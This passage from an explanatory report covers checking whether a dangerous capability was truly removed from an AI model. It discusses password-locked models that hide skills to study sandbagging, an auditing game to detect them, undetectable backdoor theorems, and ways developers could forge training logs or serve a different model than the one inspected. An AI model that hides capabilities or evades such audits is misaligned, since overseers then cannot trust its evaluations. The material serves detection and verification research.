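Most testers would ask ordinary weapons questions, which don't contain the password that unlocks the capability, so the model would get the same low score on three million questions as on 300. The larger sample would only measure the model's locked behaviour more precisely.

### Password-locked models

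If a model hides a skill behind a password, testers can get around the password by training the model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with about seven billion weights to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the locked skills without it. Because they had the password, they knew how much skill there was to recover, which a real inspector would not.

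For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Unlocking one skill could unlock others, even ones behind different passwords. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, they rewarded the model's better attempts, which often worked if its first attempts were good enough to build on.

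The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on a weaker model's examples outperformed that model but stayed below their own full ability, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds what people can demonstrate.

A verifier can't always expect to have good demonstrations of what a leading model might do. In 2024 this was mostly a worry about the future. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* described a new algorithm for a famous logic problem. An internal model had found the core of the algorithm without human input, and nobody could have written a correct demonstration of that solution a month earlier.

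### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether investigators could tell locked models from benign ones. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were locked, and had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one of the tasks, which included reasoning, programming, difficult science questions and hacking challenges. The other three were benign, though the red team had given two of them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to identify the locked models without knowing how the red team had trained them.

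In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of concealment of at least 90% to each locked model and at most 50% to each benign one. The table shows its estimates.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
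|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with an odd writing style | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In phase one the blue team judged only Oak correctly and raised false alarms on all three benign models. The only one of the five models it recommended deploying was Cedar, which was not benign. In phase two it correctly flagged Cedar and cleared Maple, but it lost confidence in its correct judgement of Oak and still raised false alarms on the other two benign models. Some of the estimates were probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confidence.

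Expectations can mislead an investigator, as they did with Yew. Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team already had the small model as a trusted reference, but the extra layers made Yew look larger, so the team expected more from it and took its ordinary mistakes to be deliberate.

Fine-tuning on one correct example was the most useful method. It restored the full performance of both locked models on the tasks where they underperformed. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. One example raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the gain overstated how much of Oak's ability had been hidden. One example also raised Baobab's score on the science questions by ten points, which helps explain why the blue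 team kept suspecting it.

Undoing concealment was therefore easier than proving it had happened. This matters less to someone checking a removal claim, who mainly needs to know whether the skill comes back more easily than in a clean baseline. But the examples had to come from the right task. Training Oak on other tasks did not expose it, and training the models to stop refusing requests did not expose either locked model. A tester might therefore need a correct demonstration of the dangerous task itself to check for a hidden weapons skill this way.

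The game's rules also excluded benign models that had lost more than five percentage points on any task, because the researchers had no reliable way to verify that such a model had actually lost the ability. The results therefore give no false-alarm rate for models from which a developer has honestly removed a skill, which is the case that matters most for verifying removal.

The blue team did better in an earlier trial with simpler models, catching one of two locked models and raising no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate general success rates, and that locked models may be easier to expose than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

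### What examining the model's internals adds

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. If it were good enough, an inspector could look for the skill directly, without getting the model to display it. In the auditing game, the blue team used probes trained to distinguish a model's activations when it plays an honest character from those when it plays a dishonest one. The probes gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tasks, when every other method suggested that Cedar was benign. The blue team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them.

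The probes could not distinguish Oak's locked behaviour from its unlocked behaviour, and in Baobab they gave false alarms on harmless quirks of style. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews later work and finds that probes' performance still varies between models and generalises poorly across types of deception.

Suppose a probe flags half of all concealing models and a third of honest ones, and a verifier starts out 20% sure that a certain model is concealing something. If the probe stays silent, the verifier should be about 16% sure:

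(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.67) = 0.16

A flag would raise the figure only to about 27%. The true rates for a leading model might be better or worse, and to measure them, researchers would need many models that they know are hiding a skill in the way the verifier fears.

Changing a model's internals can provide stronger evidence than reading them. The 2026 work on attention heads intervenes on these components, which carry information between tokens, to try to recover a withheld skill. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to activations, which should normally make a model worse, so an improvement is suspicious. An intervention that uses no examples of the task can't teach the model new facts about it, so if the model then performs well, the skill was probably already there. This avoids one of the main ambiguities of fine-tuning. If performance doesn't improve, the tester may simply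 have intervened in the wrong place.

As of 2026, interpretability is therefore useful for finding leads, such as which of several models should get a long recovery test. It is much less useful as evidence that a capability is absent.

### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

Better instruments might improve those odds, but in some cases cryptography limits what they can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it reverse any decision by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

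An honest training procedure, Train, returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest procedure, Backdoor, returns a classifier h* and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which

h*(x′) = −h*(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h* from h noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

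The first theorem covers testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. It states that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), every training procedure has a backdoor that these testers cannot detect. The backdoor's key works like the secret behind a digital signature. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret can produce one.

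In the second theorem, the tester also has the weights and the training data. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, a backdoor can remain undetectable in classifiers produced by one method, random Fourier features. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple type of neural network, based on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network of points (the planted clique problem).

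For large language models, the first theorem is more worrying because its method works on any model. It supports the conclusion of the password calculation, that questioning alone can't rule out a secret trigger. But the researchers made no attempt to hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights. The second theorem does hide the backdoor from such a reader, but only in networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and aren't changed by training. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. The second theorem also concerns reversing a yes-or-no answer, whereas a hidden weapons skill would involve a lot of knowledge that has to be stored somewhere in the weights.

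Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes it. A recovery test that fine-tunes such a model would not recover a hidden capability. A tester who first tried to teach the model a harmless new fact would notice the problem, because the model would not learn it.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

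In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. This matters here because reversing a one-way function can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem, so a fast enough algorithm would make the first theorem's assumption false.

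The new algorithm isn't nearly fast enough. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, its running time for n variables is roughly

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

This grows more slowly than an exponential but much faster than any fixed power of n, and one-way functions only have to withstand polynomial-time attacks. The result has even less effect in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store. The result also doesn't provide a polynomial-time method for the planted clique problem.

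A November result came closer to affecting the second theorem. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on lattices with a special algebraic structure, which some new encryption standards use. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) explained that the algorithm appeared too slow to be practical even on a large quantum computer. The theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure. Anthropic found no better attack on cryptosystems built on unstructured lattices, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) judged that Anthropic's other findings strengthened the theoretical foundation of those cryptosystems.

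Both theorems therefore still hold. If the lattice assumption later failed, testers might gain a way to detect that one kind of backdoor, but they would be no closer to a general detector for language models.

The second theorem also shows that an audit of a developer's training code and data can miss tampering. The dishonest company in that construction runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

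## Checking the removal process itself

A developer that locks a skill behind a password has to train the model to respond to that password, and complete training records would include the examples used to do this. A verifier who could trust those records wouldn't have to guess the password. Much of the research on checking such records grew out of privacy law, which can require a company to delete a person's data and show that a model trained on that data no longer depends on it.

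### Why weights cannot show which data produced them

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that nobody can settle such a claim by examining the weights. Training usually handles examples in small batches. For each example, the algorithm calculates a gradient, and it then applies the average:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient of the batch

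Suppose a batch contains a forbidden document with a gradient of 6 and a permitted one with a gradient of 2. The average is 4. Two permitted documents with gradients of 3 and 5 have the same average, so they would change the weight by the same amount. A developer that had promised to retrain without the forbidden document could therefore leave the model alone and edit the training log, replacing each batch that contained the document with a permitted batch that has nearly the same effect. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

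They tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each batch containing the image to be forgotten, they drew many random batches of other images and kept the one whose effect on the network's weights was closest. With 1,000 images in a batch, the substitute produced weights within about a millionth of a unit of the original result. They concluded that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it ran, and that someone outside has to check that the developer ran it.

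*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier can easily detect existing forgeries because they don't match the original gradients closely enough, although exact matches may exist in theory. Even a mismatch of a millionth of a unit may reveal a forgery. How far a verifier can trust a log therefore depends on how precisely the verifier can repeat the training.

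### What this means for a claim about capability

Two copies of the same weights, run with the same software and tools, can do the same things, whatever data produced them. One developer might train a model on virology papers while another somehow reaches identical weights without them. A privacy regulator should treat the two models differently because only one was trained on the papers, but someone worried about biological weapons should consider them equally dangerous.

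A capability claim can still be tested even if logs can be forged, because it is about what the weights can do, and recovery tests check that directly. Even an honest log doesn't guarantee a safe model, because permitted documents may teach the same skill as the forbidden ones.

Records are useful because tests on the finished model can miss a hidden capability. A recovery test may use the wrong examples or stop too early, but neither mistake affects a check of the training data. If both kinds of evidence indicate that the capability is gone, a verifier has much better reason to believe it.

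### What goes into a training transcript

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed keeping a log to settle disputes over who trained a model. The real owner could produce checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), while a thief would supposedly need as much computation to fake them as to train a model. This was too optimistic. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) introduced forgeries that took a fraction of the computation earlier ones did, and concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of deep learning.

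Someone verifying removal also faces a dishonest developer, who is better equipped than a thief with only the final weights. The developer has the genuine log and may need to alter only a few entries. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents checks designed for this opponent.

Their method begins with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The developer hashes every document and combines the results into a seed:

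seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), s)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and s is a small random number that lets the developer run the experiment more than once. The resulting seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later swaps one document, the whole order changes and no longer matches the checkpoints. The developer also can't pick batches to steer the model, which forging requires.

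During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. Afterwards it gives the verifier a transcript made up of the data, code, settings and checkpoints. It has to save all this at the time because, like Iraq, it could not recreate missing records later.

The verifier then picks a segment between two checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the training on the listed documents, and compares the result with the later one:

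error = distance between re-run and reported weights ÷ average distance the two moved during the segment

If the weights moved about 10 units during the segment and the re-run ends 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, which has to allow for small differences between machines.

Re-running training takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues use a lighter test to decide which parts to re-run. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, but the effect fades. The verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the documents that supposedly came just before it. Running the tests on 1% of the documents adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting re-runs. The table shows how the checks expose four kinds of forgery, which the researchers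 tried on a language model with 124 million weights.

| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another that used secret data | The weights jump unusually far at the join, and the model has not memorised the earlier data |
| Fills the jump with fake checkpoints that are averages of the two models | The fake checkpoints show no fresh memorisation of the documents listed for them |
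| Leaves out documents that it reported using | Too many of them are as unfamiliar to the model as documents held back from training |
| Adds documents that it did not report | Re-running the segment gives different weights |

Secret additions are the hardest to find, and they matter most for a hidden capability. The memorisation test can't detect them because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Re-running did expose an addition of computer code to one segment, even though the addition was only 5%. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could escape detection because the verifier might not find those segments suspicious enough to re-run.

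### The chance of picking a false segment

If a run has m segments, k of them false, and the verifier re-runs r segments picked at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − C(m − k, r) / C(m, r). *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the results for ten checks on a run of 200 steps, shown in the middle column. The last column shows how many checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one, calculated with the same formula.

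| False segments out of 200 | Chance of catching one with 10 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 190 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 90 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 51 |

The first row is the worrying one because Che and colleagues restored much of a model's removed biology knowledge in 16 training steps, and a developer could fit the same training into a single segment. It would probably do this near the end, where later training is least likely to undo the effect. A verifier should therefore re-run the last few segments every time and draw the others at random. The draw has to come after the developer has committed to its records, so that it can't alter the records of the chosen segments. Xia and colleagues have the developer commit by sealing the records with a combined hash.

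They also tried to improve the odds by checking more of the steps with unusual reported errors or weight changes. For a 90% chance of picking a false step, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the developer had secretly changed the learning rate. It raised audit time by 38% where the developer had skipped updates, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the cheating was, which a real verifier would not have.

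Unlearning is easier to check than a full training run, because it is usually short enough for a verifier to repeat all of it.

### Forged proofs and exact replay

A forger can exploit the tolerance, which exists because computers round their results and different chips add numbers in different orders. If a machine kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Training involves an enormous number of such sums.

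Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, tested two ways a developer could fake retraining. In the one that takes less work, the developer edits the old log and slightly alters the checkpoints. On a set of small photographs, the resulting model scored 100 out of 100 on the images it was supposed to have forgotten, while a model that was actually retrained scored 84, so the faked model had kept what it learned from them. But its log contained errors of up to about a thousandth of a unit, and a verifier that allowed no error would reject it.

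In the other attack, the developer does retrain without the forbidden images, but replaces them with permitted images chosen for their similar effect. Every step is genuine, so the log passes even an exact check. This makes the attack the more alarming of the two in principle, but it preserved almost nothing extra, at least in these small image models. On the same photographs, the model scored between 82 and 84, about the same as after honest retraining. Setting the image order with a seed would make the attack harder still, because the developer could then favour certain images only by repeating them in the declared dataset, where a verifier could see them.

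Exact replay has become much more practical since then. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced training exactly on three types of graphics chip, for models with up to 117 million weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn (September 2026) describe a language model with 1.6 billion weights that they trained on 400 billion tokens, using software that adds numbers in the same order on every machine. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on ordinary hardware and should get the same result to the last bit, so volunteers could check the whole run by dividing the steps between them.

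The training ran about five times slower than it would have with ordinary optimised software, which few leading developers would accept. Xia and colleagues made the slowdown much smaller by requiring the verifier to use the same type of chip and software as the developer. Recording and exact arithmetic added 13 to 50% to the training time of a model with seven billion weights. Their replays exactly matched the original for all 2,100 steps they tested, on models with up to 14 billion weights, but the steps came from small fine-tuning runs, not the training of a new model on thousands of chips.

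Cryptography offers another way to avoid the tolerance. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes systems that run unlearning inside protected hardware or produce a mathematical proof that each step was correct. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered general cryptographic proofs of training too slow to be practical. Even a perfect proof wouldn't rule out Zhang and colleagues' second attack, because every calculation in it is correct. Someone would still have to judge whether the choice of data was reasonable.

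### Linking the inspected model to the one in service

A developer could have one model inspected and offer customers another, or leave the original model in service and hide the difference from testers. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, did the second with image classifiers. They left one model unchanged and put a gate in front of it that recognised the exact images it was supposed to have forgotten. For those images, the gate returned the kind of answer the model gives for images it has never seen. This trick, and another that retrained only the last layer, fooled checks based on the models' answers at least 97% of the time. A check that compared the models' internal activity before and after the supposed unlearning rejected more than 99% of the deceptions. But it depends on the verifier running the model the developer submitted, and it doesn't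 show which model customers get.

For an open-weight model, the verifier publishes the hash of the file it inspected, and anyone who downloads the model can check that their copy has the same hash. When the model stays on the developer's servers, outsiders can't see the file, so they need evidence from the hardware that runs it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses using security features built into AI chips. With secure boot, a chip loads only approved software. That software can hash the weights as it loads them, and the chip can sign the hash with a secret key that its maker installed, a process called hardware attestation. A verifier then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the inspected file.

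The attestation has to cover more than the main weights. Developers often attach a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, and that file could restore a removed skill while the main hash stayed the same. They also compress models to make them run faster, which changes the hash even if nobody is cheating. A verifier would then have to inspect the compressed version or repeat the compression.

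Attestation also requires trusting the chip's maker, and a rival state may not. Baker and colleagues warn that this approach has unsolved technical problems and that insecure chips may need replacing. As an alternative, they describe re-running declared work on separate, physically secured chips. For example, the developer could record a hash of every answer its service gives, and the verifier could later pick 300 answers and try to reproduce them with the inspected weights. If all 300 matched, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers came from anything else. This would expose a developer that had switched models for everyone, but probably not one that kept serving the original model to a few favoured customers.

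### Which claims the records can support

Process evidence is most useful for verifying data filtering, because the developer's claim is about the training data. One use that Choi and colleagues list is checking a developer's claim that its model "lacks a certain ability" because it trained only on certain data. With a trustworthy transcript, a verifier can run its own filter over every document. This is practical, since the filter that O'Brien and colleagues used took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Reading a sample is a weaker check. If experts read 3,000 random documents and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one document in 1,000 is dangerous, but a dataset of 500 million documents could still contain almost 500,000 dangerous ones.

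Records can also confirm that a distilled model started from random weights, or that training on dangerous text changed only the weights that the developer later deleted. They are much weaker evidence that refusal training or unlearning removed a capability, because these methods often leave it in the weights even when the developer applies them honestly.

A transcript also can't reveal a skill such as hacking if the model learned it from ordinary programming data, because every document would count as permitted. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model generates much of its training data as it goes, so the developer can't hash the data in advance.

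A developer could also do one clean run for the verifier and a secret one elsewhere, or finish the clean run and then retrain a copy. The transcript would be accurate in both cases, so a verifier would have to look outside it to find the second model, for instance by monitoring the developer's computing power.

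## Accounting for copies and watching for rebuilding

Suppose a developer removes a dangerous skill from a model, and both the recovery tests and the training records support its claim. The developer may still have the skill on another disk. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single drive that someone could carry in a pocket. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it takes about 13 minutes to send:

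8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

A verifier therefore has to ask where else the capability exists and, if nowhere, how quickly the developer could get it back.

### Where copies survive

| Where the skill may survive | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints saved during training | Training logs and storage records |
| Backups | The index of the backup system, and a search of old drives and tapes |
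| Servers of cloud companies and other partners | Contracts, transfer logs and the partners' own declarations |
| Versions fine-tuned for other purposes | Comparing their weights with the original's |
| Smaller models distilled from the original | Training records, or testing each model for the skill |
| Stolen copies | Network logs or police work, and often nothing |
| Published weights | Anyone can find them, but nobody can recall them |

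Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a verifier with the original can often recognise models fine-tuned from it. A distilled student that started from random weights doesn't resemble its teacher in this way, so the verifier would need records of how the developer trained it.

If a developer saved 200 checkpoints during training and the model learned the skill halfway through, about 100 of them still contain it. But the verifier needs the checkpoints to check the training records. One solution is to encrypt them and split the key between the developer and the verifier, so that neither can open them alone. The two can then destroy the checkpoints together once the checks are finished.

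A developer could declare an inventory that gives each copy's hash, location and parent model, and the people with access to it. A verifier might then try to draw up a material balance:

copies made = copies still held + copies deleted + copies lost or stolen

The weak point is the left side of the balance, the number of copies ever made. UNSCOM could ask the supplier how many missiles Iraq had imported, but copies of a file are recorded only in the developer's own logs, if anywhere. The balance is more convincing if the developer has always stored the weights encrypted, with the key inside a tamper-resistant device that records each use. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. But this works only if nobody ever saved the decrypted weights or copied the key, which is typically just 32 bytes long and therefore easy to copy.

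### Proving that one device is empty

A verifier can sometimes prove that a particular device has been wiped. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed a method for cheap wireless sensors that might contain malicious software. It has three steps:

1. The verifier sends the device random bits, exactly as many as its memory can hold.
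2. The device writes them over everything it had stored.
3. The device sends them all back, and the verifier compares them with what it sent.

If the device still held one kilobyte of old data, it would have no room for 8,192 of the random bits. Random data can't be compressed, so the device would have to guess the missing bits, with a 1 in 2⁸¹⁹² chance of getting them all right.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns only a short code calculated from the data with a key. The key is the last part of the random data and is at least 128 bits long. The device can't begin the calculation until the key arrives, by which time it must have stored everything else. An ordinary hash needs no key, so the device could calculate it as the data arrived and discard the data. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took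 about 59 seconds and the fastest version of the calculation took about 28.

The device can save more time by calculating the code from a random selection of memory blocks. If malicious code occupies 1% of the blocks and the verifier checks 512, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵¹² ≈ 99.4%

(The paper gives 99.94%, which doesn't match its formula.) A whole model would be easier to catch. A one-terabyte model hidden on a four-terabyte drive fills a quarter of it, so 20 random checks would miss it about one time in 300. But the owner may not need to hide the whole model. The unlearning method RMU changes only three layers, so the old weights from those layers would be enough to undo it.

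The proof also assumes that the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and that nobody has modified the hardware. A small part of the memory must hold instructions that an attacker can't change. The device must have no outside help during the test, and Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming its radio to ensure this. Later researchers proposed timing each answer so that the device can't fetch it from a distant helper.

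Most of these assumptions fail in a data centre. Its servers are connected to one another, technicians can add drives, and flash drives usually contain more memory than they report. The amount of storage is also a problem, because filling 100 petabytes over one 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about two and a half years, although using many connections at once would shorten this.

Even a perfect result covers only the device tested. If the owner copied the model to a second drive the day before, the first drive would still pass. Secure erasure is therefore most useful for a few computers that were isolated from the start, such as those on which testers restore a removed capability, because the verifier can choose the hardware, control the connections and wipe everything afterwards.

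### What regulators have accepted as proof

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on data they should not have collected or kept. Digiday traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. That order covered algorithms as well as the Facebook data behind them.

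| Company | What it had to destroy | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app | Models developed with users' biometric information | 90 days | Sworn written statement |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | Models developed with data from a children's app | 90 days | Sworn written statement |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Customers' photos and videos, and models derived from them | 45 days | Yearly certification by the chief executive |
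| Anthropic | Pirated book files, but no models | 30 days after final judgment | Written certification to the authors' lawyers |

The Everalbum terms, set out in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, required more than a signature. The company had to keep all records needed to show compliance, and the FTC could demand further sworn reports within ten days. FTC staff could interview anyone connected with the company who agreed to be interviewed, and could pose as customers or suppliers. If another law required the company to keep some of the material, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, it had to list what it kept and why, then confirm that the material was destroyed within 30 days after that requirement ended.

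The WW order, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), used almost the same wording for destroying models. Rite Aid's order dealt more directly with copies. According to Skadden's *Proposed FTC Order Suggests Blueprint for AI Adoption* (2024), the company had 60 days to notify every third party that had received the material and require it to delete its copies. Rite Aid also had to obtain independent assessments, but the FTC describes these as covering the company's information security programme.

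These orders are usually broader than a capability claim. They cover any model developed even partly with the forbidden data, so nobody has to work out whether an edited model still retains what it learned from that data. But the proof is mostly the company's sworn statement. Whoever signs a false one risks prosecution, which is a real deterrent if employees know about a hidden copy and might report it. The deterrent is weaker if only two or three people know, and it doesn't help with a copy that everyone has forgotten.

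Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), it must also destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries and every copy that originates from them. It may keep copies it made by scanning books. The court entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), which put the deadline at 19 August.

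The agreement lets Anthropic keep files it is legally required to preserve. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits. The files could be evidence in those cases, so this exception may matter.

One author objected to Anthropic's copyright settlement, arguing that the company should have to delete its AI models as well as the data. The judge ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that this went beyond the scope of the settlement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* quotes lawyer Tod Cohen, who considered it a win that the company "isn't required to break the models, just delete the data".

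Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is true, deleting those models would have done little to undo the piracy. The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic used only internally, and the agreement gives the authors no way to test whether the statement is true. That may be enough for a copyright dispute, where the main remedy is money, but a verifier concerned about biological weapons would also need to know about the internal models.

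### How treaties watched for rebuilding

Arms control treaties often kept inspectors in place after destruction, because the owner still had the people and the knowledge to start again.

Under the CWC, states could ask to convert a chemical weapons plant to peaceful use instead of destroying it. For ten years after the OPCW certifies a conversion, inspectors may enter any part of the plant at any time and take samples. The Executive Council then decides what further checks the plant needs. A chemical plant can switch from making pesticide to making poison, so a single inspection at conversion would have limited value.

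The UN Security Council approved plans for long-term monitoring of Iraq in October 1991, but Iraq did not accept them until November 1993. UNSCOM then installed cameras and air samplers, tagged equipment with both civilian and military uses, and repeatedly visited factories. From 1996, Iraq and its suppliers also had to report sales of such equipment. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

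When inspectors returned to Iraq, they found that it had rebuilt part of its missile industry. Hans Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had repaired large chambers for casting rocket motors, which had been destroyed years earlier under UNSCOM supervision. Iraq had also developed a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that flew up to 183 kilometres in tests, beyond the permitted 150. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy these missiles, and about 70 were destroyed before the war began in March. The casting chambers had really been destroyed the first time, but once inspections stopped, this delayed Iraq by only a few years.

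The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a factory at Votkinsk, in central Russia, had assembled. The factory went on making a permitted missile, the SS-25, which had a similar first stage. From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray missiles in their canisters, and have a few canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

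American inspectors at the missile plant never had to enter the assembly halls, because a missile stage could leave only through a gate big enough for it. A data centre's outgoing network connection is roughly equivalent to that gate. If the developer limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, sending out a one-terabyte model takes more than nine days, which gives monitors time to notice. An employee could still carry the model out on a drive, so guards would also have to check people leaving the site.

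### Watching an AI developer

A verifier could watch for rebuilding in AI partly by using a register of models and datasets, with entries for each new version and for any collection of dangerous documents. The developer might have to destroy these collections or keep them in joint custody, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to destroy specialised production equipment.

A developer could also accept limits on retraining, such as notifying the verifier before training the treated model further and repeating the recovery tests afterwards. These steps are necessary even if the developer is honest, because later training for an ordinary purpose can uncover a suppressed skill.

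The third measure is to monitor large computing sites. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking that declared computing is what the developer says it is and that none is undeclared. For the second, the verifier has to account for all the work at known data centres and search for hidden ones. It could attach devices that record the data passing between chips, or use power meters to estimate how hard the chips are working. It could also interview staff, protect whistleblowers and draw on national intelligence.

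Baker and colleagues think several of these approaches could eventually work independently, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. In 2025 they judged that the approaches relying on people needed the least preparation, and they expected owners could probably get around the technical ones until researchers made substantial progress.

Accounting for the work at a known site is another material balance:

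chips × hours = declared training + declared service to users + other declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder

A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the verifier can measure their use to within 5%, about 1.1 million chip-hours could go unexplained. Measurement this precise would expose a secret training run that used half the site for three months, which is roughly the kind of run needed to train a leading model from scratch, but fine-tuning uses far too little compute to be detected this way.

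### Why small training runs escape

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on ten million tokens, roughly the length of 100 books, therefore takes

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations

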